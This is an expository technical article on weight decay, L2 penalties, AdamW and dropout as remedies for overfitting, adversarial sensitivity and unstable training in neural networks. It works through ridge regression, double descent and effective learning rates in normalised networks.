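# Weight regularisation and dropout as remedies for unstable neural networks: evidence and theoretical limits

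## Three kinds of instability and the two remedies

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the animal in it. A training procedure adjusts numbers in the function, often millions or billions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples. People use the word "instability" for three different failures. A network can fit accidental details of its examples and then do badly on new data. It can change its answer after a change in the input that is too small to see. Or the training procedure can break down before it produces anything useful. The standard remedies are weight decay, which pulls the adjustable numbers towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A remedy for one of these failures need not help with another.

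### Networks, weights and training

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. We write w for the list of all the weights.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and the loss L(w) is that measure: a single number, averaged over the training examples, which is low when the outputs match the correct answers. If the loss is the squared error, an output of 0.7 where the right answer is 1 contributes 0.09. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L(w), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights the other way:

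w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. In practice the gradient usually comes from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

Training error is the error on the examples that the procedure learned from, and validation error is the error on examples kept out of training. Because practitioners choose their settings by looking at the validation error, it slightly underestimates the error on new examples, so careful researchers keep a separate test set for the end. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) did this for speech and object recognition in the paper that introduced dropout, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They compared many network designs on a validation set and ran the best one on the test set.

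### What can go wrong

Stability to the training data means that the trained network changes little when one training example is replaced with another. Curve fitting can be unstable in this sense. For example, five noisy measurements at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 might lie roughly on a straight line. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, so it can pass through all five points exactly, but it gets zero training error by fitting the noise. If the middle measurement rises by 0.1, the best-fitting line's prediction at x = 5 changes by 0.02, while the polynomial's changes by 1.0, fifty times as much. The difference is smaller inside the range of the data. At x = 0.5, the line's prediction changes by 0.02 and the polynomial's by 0.055.

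This is overfitting. The fit includes details of the training set that do not hold for new data, so the error on new data rises. Networks are prone to it for the same reason as the polynomial. Hinton and colleagues describe how, with enough hidden units and few labelled examples, many different settings of the weights fit the training set almost perfectly, but almost all of them do worse on test data than on the training set.

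A trained network is stable to its input if its output changes little when the input changes slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, lacked this stability. They took photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choice. This way, they got AlexNet to label a variety of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the altered pictures looked the same as the originals. A small change chosen to make the network wrong is called an adversarial perturbation.

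A training run is stable if it proceeds without spikes, divergence or uncontrolled oscillation of the loss. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is 50w², so the gradient is 100w and the curvature is 100. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then multiplies w by 1 − 100η. With η = 0.015 the factor is −0.5, so w overshoots zero at every step but still converges to it. With η = 0.021 the factor is −1.1, and the loss grows by 21% per step, or nearly sevenfold in ten steps. The boundary between convergence and divergence is η = 2/curvature, which is 0.02 here. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights change. If the weights enter a sharply curved region, the loss rises rapidly, and if they then reach a flatter one, it falls again, producing a spike.

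Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that sharpness tends to rise during training until it hovers around 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The loss then rises on some steps and falls on others, but training does not diverge, because the oscillations push the weights back towards flatter regions. A bumpy loss curve therefore does not necessarily mean that the run has failed. Saether and colleagues also point out that "training stability" has several meanings in the literature, including the size of the signals that pass between layers and the way the network's outputs evolve.

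### Why one kind of stability does not bring the others

One of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained shows this separation clearly. It had two hidden layers of 100 units and learned to read MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. After training to convergence, it had no training errors and a test error of 1.64%, so it had overfitted very little. Yet an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, chosen separately for each image, made it misread every digit in the training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. The small distortions that caused errors lay in particular directions, which an optimisation procedure finds easily but random noise almost never hits.

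The same experiments included a much cruder linear classifier with extremely strong weight decay. It got 20% of the test digits wrong but was harder to fool than the more accurate model, requiring a distortion of 0.14 to fool it on every training image. The two models differ in architecture as well as weight decay, so the comparison can't show that weight decay caused the difference. It does show that accuracy on new data and stability to changes in the input can move in opposite directions. Depth is not the cause of the instability either. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers share the problem, although researchers had often treated it as a flaw of deep networks.

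Larger networks show the same gap more starkly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test for image classifiers. It measures robust accuracy, the fraction of images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within a set distance. Computing this exactly is infeasible for large networks, so the benchmark runs four different attacks and counts the images still classified correctly under all of them, which gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an ordinarily trained network classified 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but its robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5 was 0.00%. Because this figure is an upper bound, the true value must also be zero. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the same kind of network has an accuracy of 73.46% on images with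 everyday corruptions such as blur, about a fifth lower than on unaltered images.

### Lipschitz constant and margin

Two numbers measure a network's stability to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If changing an input from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the output from 1.0 to 1.3, the ratio for that pair is 30, so the constant is at least 30. The margin is the gap between the scores of the predicted class and the runner-up.

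Suppose a classifier gives a picture a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.4 for "dog", a margin of 0.6, and suppose each score has a Lipschitz constant of 3. A change of size 0.1 in the input can lower the cat score to 1.7 at worst and raise the dog score to 1.7 at best. Any smaller change therefore leaves the label alone. In general the label is safe within a distance of

margin / (2 × Lipschitz constant).

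With a constant of 30 in place of 3, the safe distance in the example shrinks to 0.01.

The margin and the Lipschitz constant mean little separately. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the margin to 0.06 and the constant to 0.3, but changes neither the labels nor the perturbations that flip them. A training method can therefore lower the Lipschitz constant just by shrinking the outputs, without making the network more stable. Croce and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they compared networks of one architecture. They searched for the steepest change in output near each of 256 images, then repeated the measurement with the outputs rescaled to a common length. Without rescaling, the ordinarily trained network was less smooth at every layer than all the networks trained for robustness.

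### Stability is trivial without accuracy

A network that outputs zero for every input is perfectly stable. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, replacing a training example doesn't affect it, and it needs no training run that could fail. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, a mathematical study of networks that reconstruct images, uses this network to explain why stability alone is easy to achieve. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) call a classifier with a constant output "perfectly robust yet useless" in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. With ten equally common classes, such a classifier would be right one time in ten. Any remedy should therefore be judged by how much stability it brings at a given accuracy.

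Stability to the input is known to come with a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reported in 2014 that no model had yet resisted adversarial perturbations while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench collection. Adversarial training uses inputs perturbed in the worst way found within a set distance. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under the standard attacks, though the RobustBench leaderboard has since lowered the second figure to 73.10% after a stronger attack. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

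Part of that 5.9-point gap comes from comparing different architectures. Where Bunzel could find an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture, the average loss of accuracy was still 4 to 14 points, depending on the dataset and the type of perturbation. However, in the full set of comparisons, some against a closely related architecture, two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

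### Where weight decay and dropout come from

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing it. The idea was first used to stabilise solutions to mathematical problems, before it was applied to neural networks. *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization* (Tikhonov, 1963) deals with problems whose solution is not unique or changes greatly with small errors in the data. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) traces the penalty on squared weights to Tikhonov's work in 1943.

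Statisticians know the method as ridge regression. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, recommended it against the "general instability" of ordinary least-squares estimates, following a suggestion Hoerl made in 1962. The method accepts a little systematic error so that the estimates vary much less with the noise in the data. As the penalty grows without limit, the estimate shrinks to zero, which again gives the zero network. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, gave an early mathematical account of why the method helps neural networks, and credited Hinton with observing in 1987 that it does.

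Dropout is the newer remedy. Each time Hinton and colleagues showed the network a training example, they left out each hidden unit with probability 0.5, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. On MNIST, the best published result for a standard network without special tricks was 160 errors in 10,000 test images. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and also leaving out a random 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Those networks also had a cap on the size of the weights leading into each hidden unit, so the original experiment combined dropout with a control on the weights.

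Dropout's inventors designed it to reduce overfitting, and Krogh and Hertz studied weight decay for the same purpose. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) give the classical intuition that large weights cause sharp transitions inside the network, so that small changes in input produce large changes in output. By that reasoning, weight decay would also remedy instability to the input. Saether and colleagues observe that practitioners today routinely credit weight decay with stabilising training as well.

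Even the original claim is disputed. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier for many epochs (passes through the data) and found that weight decay lowered the test error, even though the classifier still reached zero training error. They conclude that weight decay helps by changing how training moves through the possible weights, and never simply by penalising large ones in the loss.

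### What kind of claim a theorem makes

Experiments cover the networks and data that someone has tried. Theorems reach further, but their force depends heavily on their form.

Some results are guarantees that depend on assumptions. For instance, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* proves that an algorithm can produce stable and accurate networks for image recovery if the measurements satisfy a certain condition. If they don't, the guarantee no longer applies, and the networks may or may not be unstable.

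Impossibility results often rest on constructed worst cases. Bastounis and colleagues build data distributions on which a network makes no training or validation errors, yet tiny perturbations change its label on nearly half of the data. A stable network of the same architecture also exists. Their proof places the data exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. One such construction refutes any guarantee that covers all possible data, but how closely real photographs resemble it is an empirical question.

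Other theorems hold for every network of a given size, however it is trained. Suppose, for example, that two training images lie 0.1 apart and their labels require outputs of 0 and 1. Every network that fits both has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, regardless of weight decay or dropout. The theorems themselves relate the number of weights and the number of examples to the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for a network that fits the data. A claim about most networks, like the one in the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is weaker in one respect, because training might find one of the exceptions.

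## Weight decay as a penalty on large weights

The L2 penalty discourages large weights by adding a term to the loss that grows with them:

L_λ(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and λ is the decay strength. Doubling a weight quadruples its contribution to the penalty.

### From the penalty to the update

The gradient of the penalty is λw. A step of gradient descent on the penalised loss is therefore

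w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

With an L2 penalty, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength, and then applies the usual update from the loss gradient. If η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so a weight of 2 shrinks to 1.998 before that update. This shrinking is called weight decay, so weight decay and the L2 penalty are equivalent under plain gradient descent.

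Weight decay acts slowly. If the original loss has zero gradient with respect to a weight, t steps of decay multiply that weight by about e^(−ηλt), so it falls to 37% of its starting value after 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives as typical for large language models, this takes about 33,000 steps. Such a weight would shrink by only 14% in 5,000 steps and by 95% in 100,000.

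### The linear case, solved in full

For a linear model with squared error we can calculate exactly where training ends. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per example, and let y be the list of correct answers. The penalised loss is ½‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖². (The squared errors are summed here and not averaged, so λ is on a different scale from the λ of network training.) At the minimum the gradient is zero:

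Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw = 0, which gives ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the ridge regression that Hoerl and Kennard recommended for unstable estimates.

To see what λ does, suppose two inputs are readings from thermometers in the same room. They nearly always rise and fall together, so the data show clearly how the output responds when both rise, but contain very little about what happens when only one does. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool, finds such strong and weak directions in any table of data. Each direction has a singular value s, which is the length of the change in the list of predictions on the training examples when the weights move a distance of 1 in that direction.

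The problem then separates into one small problem per direction. The data supply a measurement z = s·w* + ε, where w* is the true weight in that direction and ε is noise. Without a penalty the best fit is z/s, which equals w* + ε/s, so a small s makes the noise much larger. With the penalty we minimise ½(sw − z)² + (λ/2)w², and the answer is

ŵ = s²/(s² + λ) · w* + s/(s² + λ) · ε.

Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives the same factors for the full problem. The first is the share of the true signal that survives, and the second replaces 1/s as the amplification of the noise. For λ = 1 they come to:

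| | Strong direction (s = 10) | Weak direction (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplied by, without penalty | 0.1 | 10 |
| Noise multiplied by, with penalty | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| True signal kept, with penalty | 99% | 1% |

The penalty barely changes the strong direction. In the weak direction, it reduces the noise from 10 times to about 0.1 times, but it also removes 99% of any true signal. This is the simplest case of trading accuracy for stability. The solution is stable in every direction because the noise factor s/(s² + λ) never exceeds 1/(2√λ), however small s is. A larger λ also limits how far the solution can move when one training example is replaced, and stability theorems make this limit precise.

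Whether the penalty reduces the error depends on the noise. If the true weight in the weak direction is 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the penalty lowers the expected squared error of that weight from 100 to 0.99. If the noise has standard deviation 0.01, the same penalty raises the error from 0.01 to 0.98. For a single direction, the λ that minimises the expected error is σ²/w*², the variance of the noise divided by the square of the true weight, and it does not depend on the singular value. The best λ is 1 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

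Real problems have many directions but only one λ, so its value has to be a compromise. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, show that the best compromise is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared true weights. The true weights aren't known in advance, so practitioners usually choose λ by cross-validation, which the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls a standard method. They split the data into parts, fit the model on all parts but one, measure the error on the part left out, and repeat this for each part and each candidate λ. In a simulation by Hastie with 100 examples and 54 inputs, the unpenalised weights were "wild but unbiased". Cross-validation gave a reasonable λ, and the shrunken weights were much closer to the true ones.

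Weight decay isn't always the best remedy, even with the best λ. Stopping gradient descent early, for example, also shrinks the weak directions. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (Stark, Köstenberger and Dörnemann, 2026) compares ridge regression, in the limit of large datasets, with every method that shrinks each direction by a continuous function of its strength. Tuned ridge is the best of them only if the true weights are, roughly, equally large on average in strong and weak directions. This fits the rule for a single direction, because one λ suits all directions only if they share the same w*².

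When there are more inputs than training examples, the best λ can be zero or even negative (a negative λ enlarges the weights). Patil, Du and Tibshirani give general conditions for this in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024). It can happen when the true signal lies mainly in the directions in which the inputs vary most, and earlier researchers had observed it in real data.

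### The penalty as a prior belief

The rule λ = σ²/w*² has a natural reading in terms of probability. Suppose that before seeing any data we believe each weight comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data is proportional to

exp(−‖Xw − y‖²/(2σ²)) · exp(−‖w‖²/(2τ²)).

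Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ² gives the ridge loss with λ = σ²/τ², so the most probable weights are the ridge solution. A large λ corresponds to a firm belief that the weights are small, or a suspicion that the data are noisy. If the belief about the weights and the noise is correct, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error.

Interpreting weight decay as a prior is less natural for a neural network, because the prior is on the weights and we usually care about the function. For example, a ReLU hidden unit might have one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing one by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the penalty rises from λ to about 50λ, so the second version is far less probable under the prior.

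An L1 penalty replaces the squares with absolute values, λΣ|wᵢ|. The L2 penalty pulls a weight w towards zero with strength λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so the weight never reaches zero. The L1 pull stays at λ however small the weight becomes. Suppose the weights that best fit the data without a penalty are 3 and 0.5, in two directions with s = 1, and let λ = 1. The L2 penalty halves them to 1.5 and 0.25. The L1 penalty subtracts 1 from the first, giving 2, and sets the second to exactly 0.

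Statisticians call linear regression with the L1 penalty the lasso, and use it to select which inputs matter. The penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, which puts more probability than a Gaussian both near zero and on very large values. Hastie explains that ridge suits problems where many inputs each contribute a little, while the lasso suits those where few contribute.

### Why Adam needed a different rule

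Most large networks are trained with Adam or a variant instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by about ηm/√v. Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar for weights with small and large gradients.

If the loss includes an L2 penalty, its gradient includes the term λw, which Adam divides by √v along with the rest of the gradient. Suppose gradients are typically of size 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and the penalty's gradient is much smaller than either. Adam then shrinks the second weight a hundred times as fast as the first because its gradients are smaller. Loshchilov and Hutter proved in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) that no L2 coefficient reproduces uniform decay unless the optimiser rescales all gradients equally.

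Their method, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηm/√v.

AdamW shrinks all weights at the same relative rate. Loshchilov and Hutter also showed that, for a simplified version of Adam in which the rescaling stays fixed, this corresponds to a sum-of-squares penalty that counts each weight in proportion to the usual size of its gradients. AdamW therefore penalises weights with large gradients more than the L2 penalty would.

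They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a 26-layer network. Adam's best results with the L2 penalty were about as good as its best results without it. AdamW's test error was 15% lower than Adam's, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Part of the gain came from a lower training loss, but AdamW also had lower test error when the training losses were similar. In another research group's comparison on recordings of brain signals, AdamW reached an accuracy of 72.04% against Adam's 61.34% with one network, and 73.68% against 71.37% with another.

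The effect of a given λ depends on the convention used. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) points out that the original AdamW paper multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at each step (apart from a schedule factor), whereas the major software libraries multiply them by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a library setting of 0.1 corresponds to 0.00003 in the original paper's convention. Using 0.1 in the original paper's formula would shrink the weights by 10% per step.

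Wang and Aitchison rearranged the AdamW update to show that the current weights are a moving average of Adam's recent steps, each divided by λ, and that the time scale 1/(ηλ) is also roughly the number of steps the average spans. They proposed that the best span, measured in epochs, stays about the same as the dataset grows. If so, doubling the dataset at a fixed batch size should halve the best λ, because an epoch then takes twice as many steps. They trained two kinds of image classifier on 80,000 to 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures. As the dataset grew, the best λ fell steeply, while the best span in epochs changed far less. A small language model showed the same pattern, though with only one run per setting.

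*Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes AdamC, a later variant of AdamW that lowers λ along with the learning rate in scale-invariant layers, where the size of the weights has no effect on the output.

### Tuned penalties and double descent

Statisticians long expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling while the model learns real patterns and rising once it fits noise. In experiments, test error fell again as models grew further, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks at the size where the model can only just fit the training set. Double descent can also occur when the model stays fixed and the dataset grows, so that adding training examples makes the model worse.

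The singular values of X explain the peak in linear regression. Suppose a model has 500 weights and the inputs are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The smallest nonzero singular value is about 9 with 1,000 examples and about 6.5 with 250. But with 500 examples it is almost always below 0.1, so an unpenalised fit multiplies the noise in the corresponding direction by more than 10.

A ridge penalty caps this amplification, so it should flatten the peak. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that it removes the peak when the inputs are Gaussian and uncorrelated with equal variance, the true relationship is linear, and λ is chosen to minimise the expected test error. Under these conditions, adding a training example never raises the expected test error, whatever the true weights and the size of the dataset.

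The best λ in this setting is dσ²/‖w*‖², where d is the number of weights. This is again the noise variance divided by the average squared true weight. In an example with 500 weights, σ = 0.5 and ‖w*‖ = 1, the best λ is 125, which limits noise amplification to about 0.045 in every direction. The proof works because adding a row to X can't lower any of its singular values, and at the best λ the expected error falls as the singular values rise. The result also holds for any λ above the best one. A similar theorem covers models of increasing size, where each model uses a random projection of the inputs.

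Without these assumptions, tuned ridge can do worse with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with two inputs, one noiseless and one very noisy, in which its expected error rises from below 8.157 with one example to above 8.179 with two. Of that error, 8 is noise that no method can remove, so the avoidable part grows by at least 14%. The same λ applies to both inputs, but the noisy one needs far more shrinkage.

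They conjectured that the guarantee extends to Gaussian inputs whose variance differs across directions. Patil and Du (2023), in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*, proved this for much more general data, in the limit where the numbers of examples and inputs grow in proportion. Patil and colleagues then extended the result to test data that differ from the training data, and showed that a badly chosen λ can bring back the non-monotone behaviour.

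The evidence for real networks is experimental. Nakkiran and colleagues trained five-layer image classifiers of many widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Test error showed double descent with little or no weight decay, but fell almost steadily as width increased when the best λ was used for each width. No single λ was best for all widths, so a fixed default λ can leave part of the peak in place. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary regularisation may be why studies of increasingly large language models generally don't find double descent.

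λ can be hard to tune. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) shows that if the inputs have very different scales, the test error can fall, rise and fall again as λ changes. The total error is the sum of U-shaped curves, one for each group of inputs, with minima at different values of λ. Using a separate penalty for each group aligns the minima, which removes the double descent and lowers the best achievable error.

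### How decay can simplify a network

The penalised loss doesn't determine how well a deep network does on new data. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers with different initial learning rates and the same low final rate. Some runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss, but had different test errors. Test error also depends on the path the weights take during training, which weight decay affects.

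Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, analysed one such effect in a network with a single number x as input and one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ aₖ · max(0, wₖx + bₖ).

Each hidden unit contributes a line with one bend. The direction of the pair (wₖ, bₖ) determines where the bend lies and which way it faces. Units with the same direction act as a single unit, so a network whose units align behaves like a much narrower one. Researchers call this alignment condensation. It was already known to occur when the initial weights are very small, but training then starts slowly. Wide networks with large initial weights fit the data quickly, but without decay the directions of their units hardly change.

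Weight decay aligns the units indirectly, through the training error it leaves behind, because decay itself shrinks (wₖ, bₖ) without turning it. At first the network fits the data much as ridge regression does, leaving an error of λ/(κ + λ) times the target in each direction, where κ measures how strongly a change in the weights moves the predictions. Ridge loses the same fraction of the signal when κ = s². The decay then gradually shrinks the weights, which lowers κ and increases the remaining error. That error turns the units towards a small number of directions. Once the sizes of the units have settled, the angles between units that turn towards the same direction shrink towards zero exponentially.

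In the main experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned a simple function from four training points. The training loss reached its minimum by epoch 447, when the units still pointed in many directions. By epoch 80,000, the units had formed tight groups and the learned function was close to the true one. The test error fell long after the network had fitted the data, a delay known as grokking.

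The theorems apply only to training with infinitely small steps. The later stages also require that each unit stays active on the same training examples, that its incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size, and that the preferred directions move slowly. Decay pushes these sizes together, but the other conditions are assumptions about the training run. Xu and colleagues also found cases where the aligned units formed more groups than the true function has bends, so alignment does not guarantee that the network recovers that function. In a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, strong decay aligned rows of the first layer's weights and improved accuracy on held-out combinations of inputs, but there is no corresponding theory yet.

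Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, developed a broader theory without this detail about individual units. They proved for a large family of networks that gradient descent with weight decay comes close to the lowest possible training loss if, among other conditions, λ is sufficiently small and a layer has more weights than there are numbers to fit. They also showed that it is sufficient for delayed improvement on new data that training, after fitting the examples, stays near the minimum long enough for the learned function's oscillations between those examples to die down.

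## What weight decay does to the training run

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, and a penalty on the size of the weights that feed into these layers cannot limit what the network computes. Batch normalisation, for example, takes the sums that enter a unit over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the weights leading into the unit by ten also multiplies the sums, their mean and their standard deviation by ten, so the result stays the same. The loss is therefore scale-invariant in those weights w, meaning that L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0.

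*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) explains that shrinking the weights of a normalised network lowers the L2 penalty without changing the outputs, so the penalty does not favour simple functions over complicated ones. Weight decay still improves these networks because of how it affects the training run.

### Weight size as a learning rate

Differentiating L(αw) = L(w) with respect to w shows that the gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w, so shrinking the weights makes the gradient larger. Differentiating with respect to α shows that the gradient is always at right angles to w, since moving along w doesn't change the loss.

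Only the direction of w affects the output, so a step is best measured by the angle through which it turns w. The step has length η‖∇L(w)‖, which is proportional to η/‖w‖, and the angle is roughly this length divided by ‖w‖. The angle is therefore roughly proportional to η/‖w‖², the effective learning rate, which quadruples when the weights are halved. By shrinking w, weight decay makes the network change faster, which van Laarhoven notes is the opposite of what one would expect from a stabilising penalty.

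The weights don't shrink forever. Let G be the length that the gradient would have if ‖w‖ were 1, so that its actual length is G/‖w‖. Since the step is at right angles to w, Pythagoras' theorem says that it increases ‖w‖² by η²G²/‖w‖². Decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two cancel when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ),

and the turn per step, ηG/‖w‖², is then √(2ηλ) radians.

G cancels, so the angle through which the weights turn at each step depends only on two settings that the practitioner chooses, the learning rate η and the decay coefficient λ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angle is 0.01 radians, or 0.57°. Without decay, the weights grow unopposed and the effective learning rate falls towards zero, so switching decay off resembles adding a schedule that lowers the learning rate.

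The effective rate at balance is √(ηλ), which follows from the formula for the norm in Van Laarhoven's paper. The paper mistakenly gives it as √(η/λ). The experiments fit the corrected version, since on CIFAR-10 with gradient descent on small batches, the best learning rate was inversely proportional to λ, which keeps ηλ constant.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives the balance for several optimisers, assuming that noise dominates the gradient. For AdamW, the turn is √(2ηλ) times a factor that depends only on how long Adam averages its gradients. In training runs of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and a small GPT-2 language model with extra normalisation, the scale-invariant layers settled at the predicted turn. With an L2 penalty inside Adam, the turn still depends on G, and in a smaller image classifier some layers turned about 30 times as fast as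 others. Kosson and colleagues think this imbalance is the main reason AdamW works better than Adam with L2. When they forced equal turns on the L2 version, it performed about as well as AdamW.

They also tested whether the turn alone accounts for the benefit of decay. Their modified optimiser holds the size of each unit's weights fixed and sets the average turn directly to the value that decay would have produced:

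| Task and measure | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed size, turn set directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| Wikipedia text, perplexity (lower is better) | 19.6 | unstable | 19.0 |
| German–English translation, BLEU score (higher is better) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |

In the first three rows, setting how fast the weights turn recovers most or all of the benefit. Translation is the exception. Its λ was so small that the original run never came near its balance, so imposing that balance from the start made the weights turn far too slowly. Retuning λ brought the score to 34.7.

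### Image classifiers trained for many epochs

D'Angelo and colleagues looked for an explanation that also covers networks without normalisation. Their explanation starts from the runs described earlier, which ended with the same penalised loss but different test errors. In these runs of an 18-layer residual network, a large learning rate for the first 250 epochs led to lower test errors than a small one.

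The proposed explanation is "loss stabilisation". Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss never reaches zero. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights can still raise a probability from 0.99 to 0.999, which lowers that example's loss from 0.010 to 0.001. As the losses shrink, the gradients differ less from one small batch to another, and the noise in training fades. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, so with a large learning rate the loss levels off above zero and the noise continues.

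D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that this noise acts as an implicit regulariser, a preference that arises from how the algorithm moves and that nobody wrote into the loss. On their account, the average position of the weights approaches a point where the gradient of the following expression is zero:

L_λ(w) + ησ²‖J(w)‖²

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and J measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, not to changes in its input. Both η and λ affect σ, so weight decay strengthens the second term through σ, even though λ doesn't appear in that term.

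The experiment to test this used Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with nine learning rates (η) and ten values of λ. The lowest test errors lay along a curve where ηλ was about 0.005, and the norm of J fell steadily as ηλ rose. The same product determines how far the weights turn at each step in scale-invariant layers, so both accounts imply that ηλ is the quantity to tune.

These measurements used a running average of the weights. When D'Angelo and colleagues instead finished training with a low learning rate, as practitioners often do, the ranking of the runs by the norm of J reversed, which doesn't fit well with the earlier measurements. They suspect that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the solution that training approaches, but this is unproven.

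"Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?" concludes in its abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning that its benefit doesn't come from the penalty in the loss. The wording in the paper's conclusion, "seldom valuable", fits the evidence better. The runs with equal penalised loss show that something else also affects the test error, but they don't prove that the penalty contributes nothing. The experiments cover image classifiers on small pictures and a language model with 124 million parameters. The claim concerns only deep networks; in linear regression, the explicit penalty does reduce error.

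### Language models and low-precision arithmetic

A language model trained for about one pass over its text has little opportunity to overfit. D'Angelo and colleagues found almost no gap between training and validation loss even without decay. Decay still improved training. When they trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps, the final training loss was lower with λ = 0.1 or 0.3 than with λ = 0, although the loss was higher with decay until near the end of the run.

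The effective learning rate explains this pattern. For Adam it is η/‖w‖, because Adam's step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Decay keeps ‖w‖ smaller and so raises the effective rate. In a simple least-squares problem, the expected error after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)ᵗ‖w₀ − w*‖² + ησ²,

where w₀ is the starting point, w* the best solution, μ the smallest curvature and σ² the variance of the gradient noise. A higher rate makes the first term vanish sooner but enlarges the second. Near the end, the usual schedule lowers the learning rate, so the noise term shrinks while the faster progress on the first term remains.

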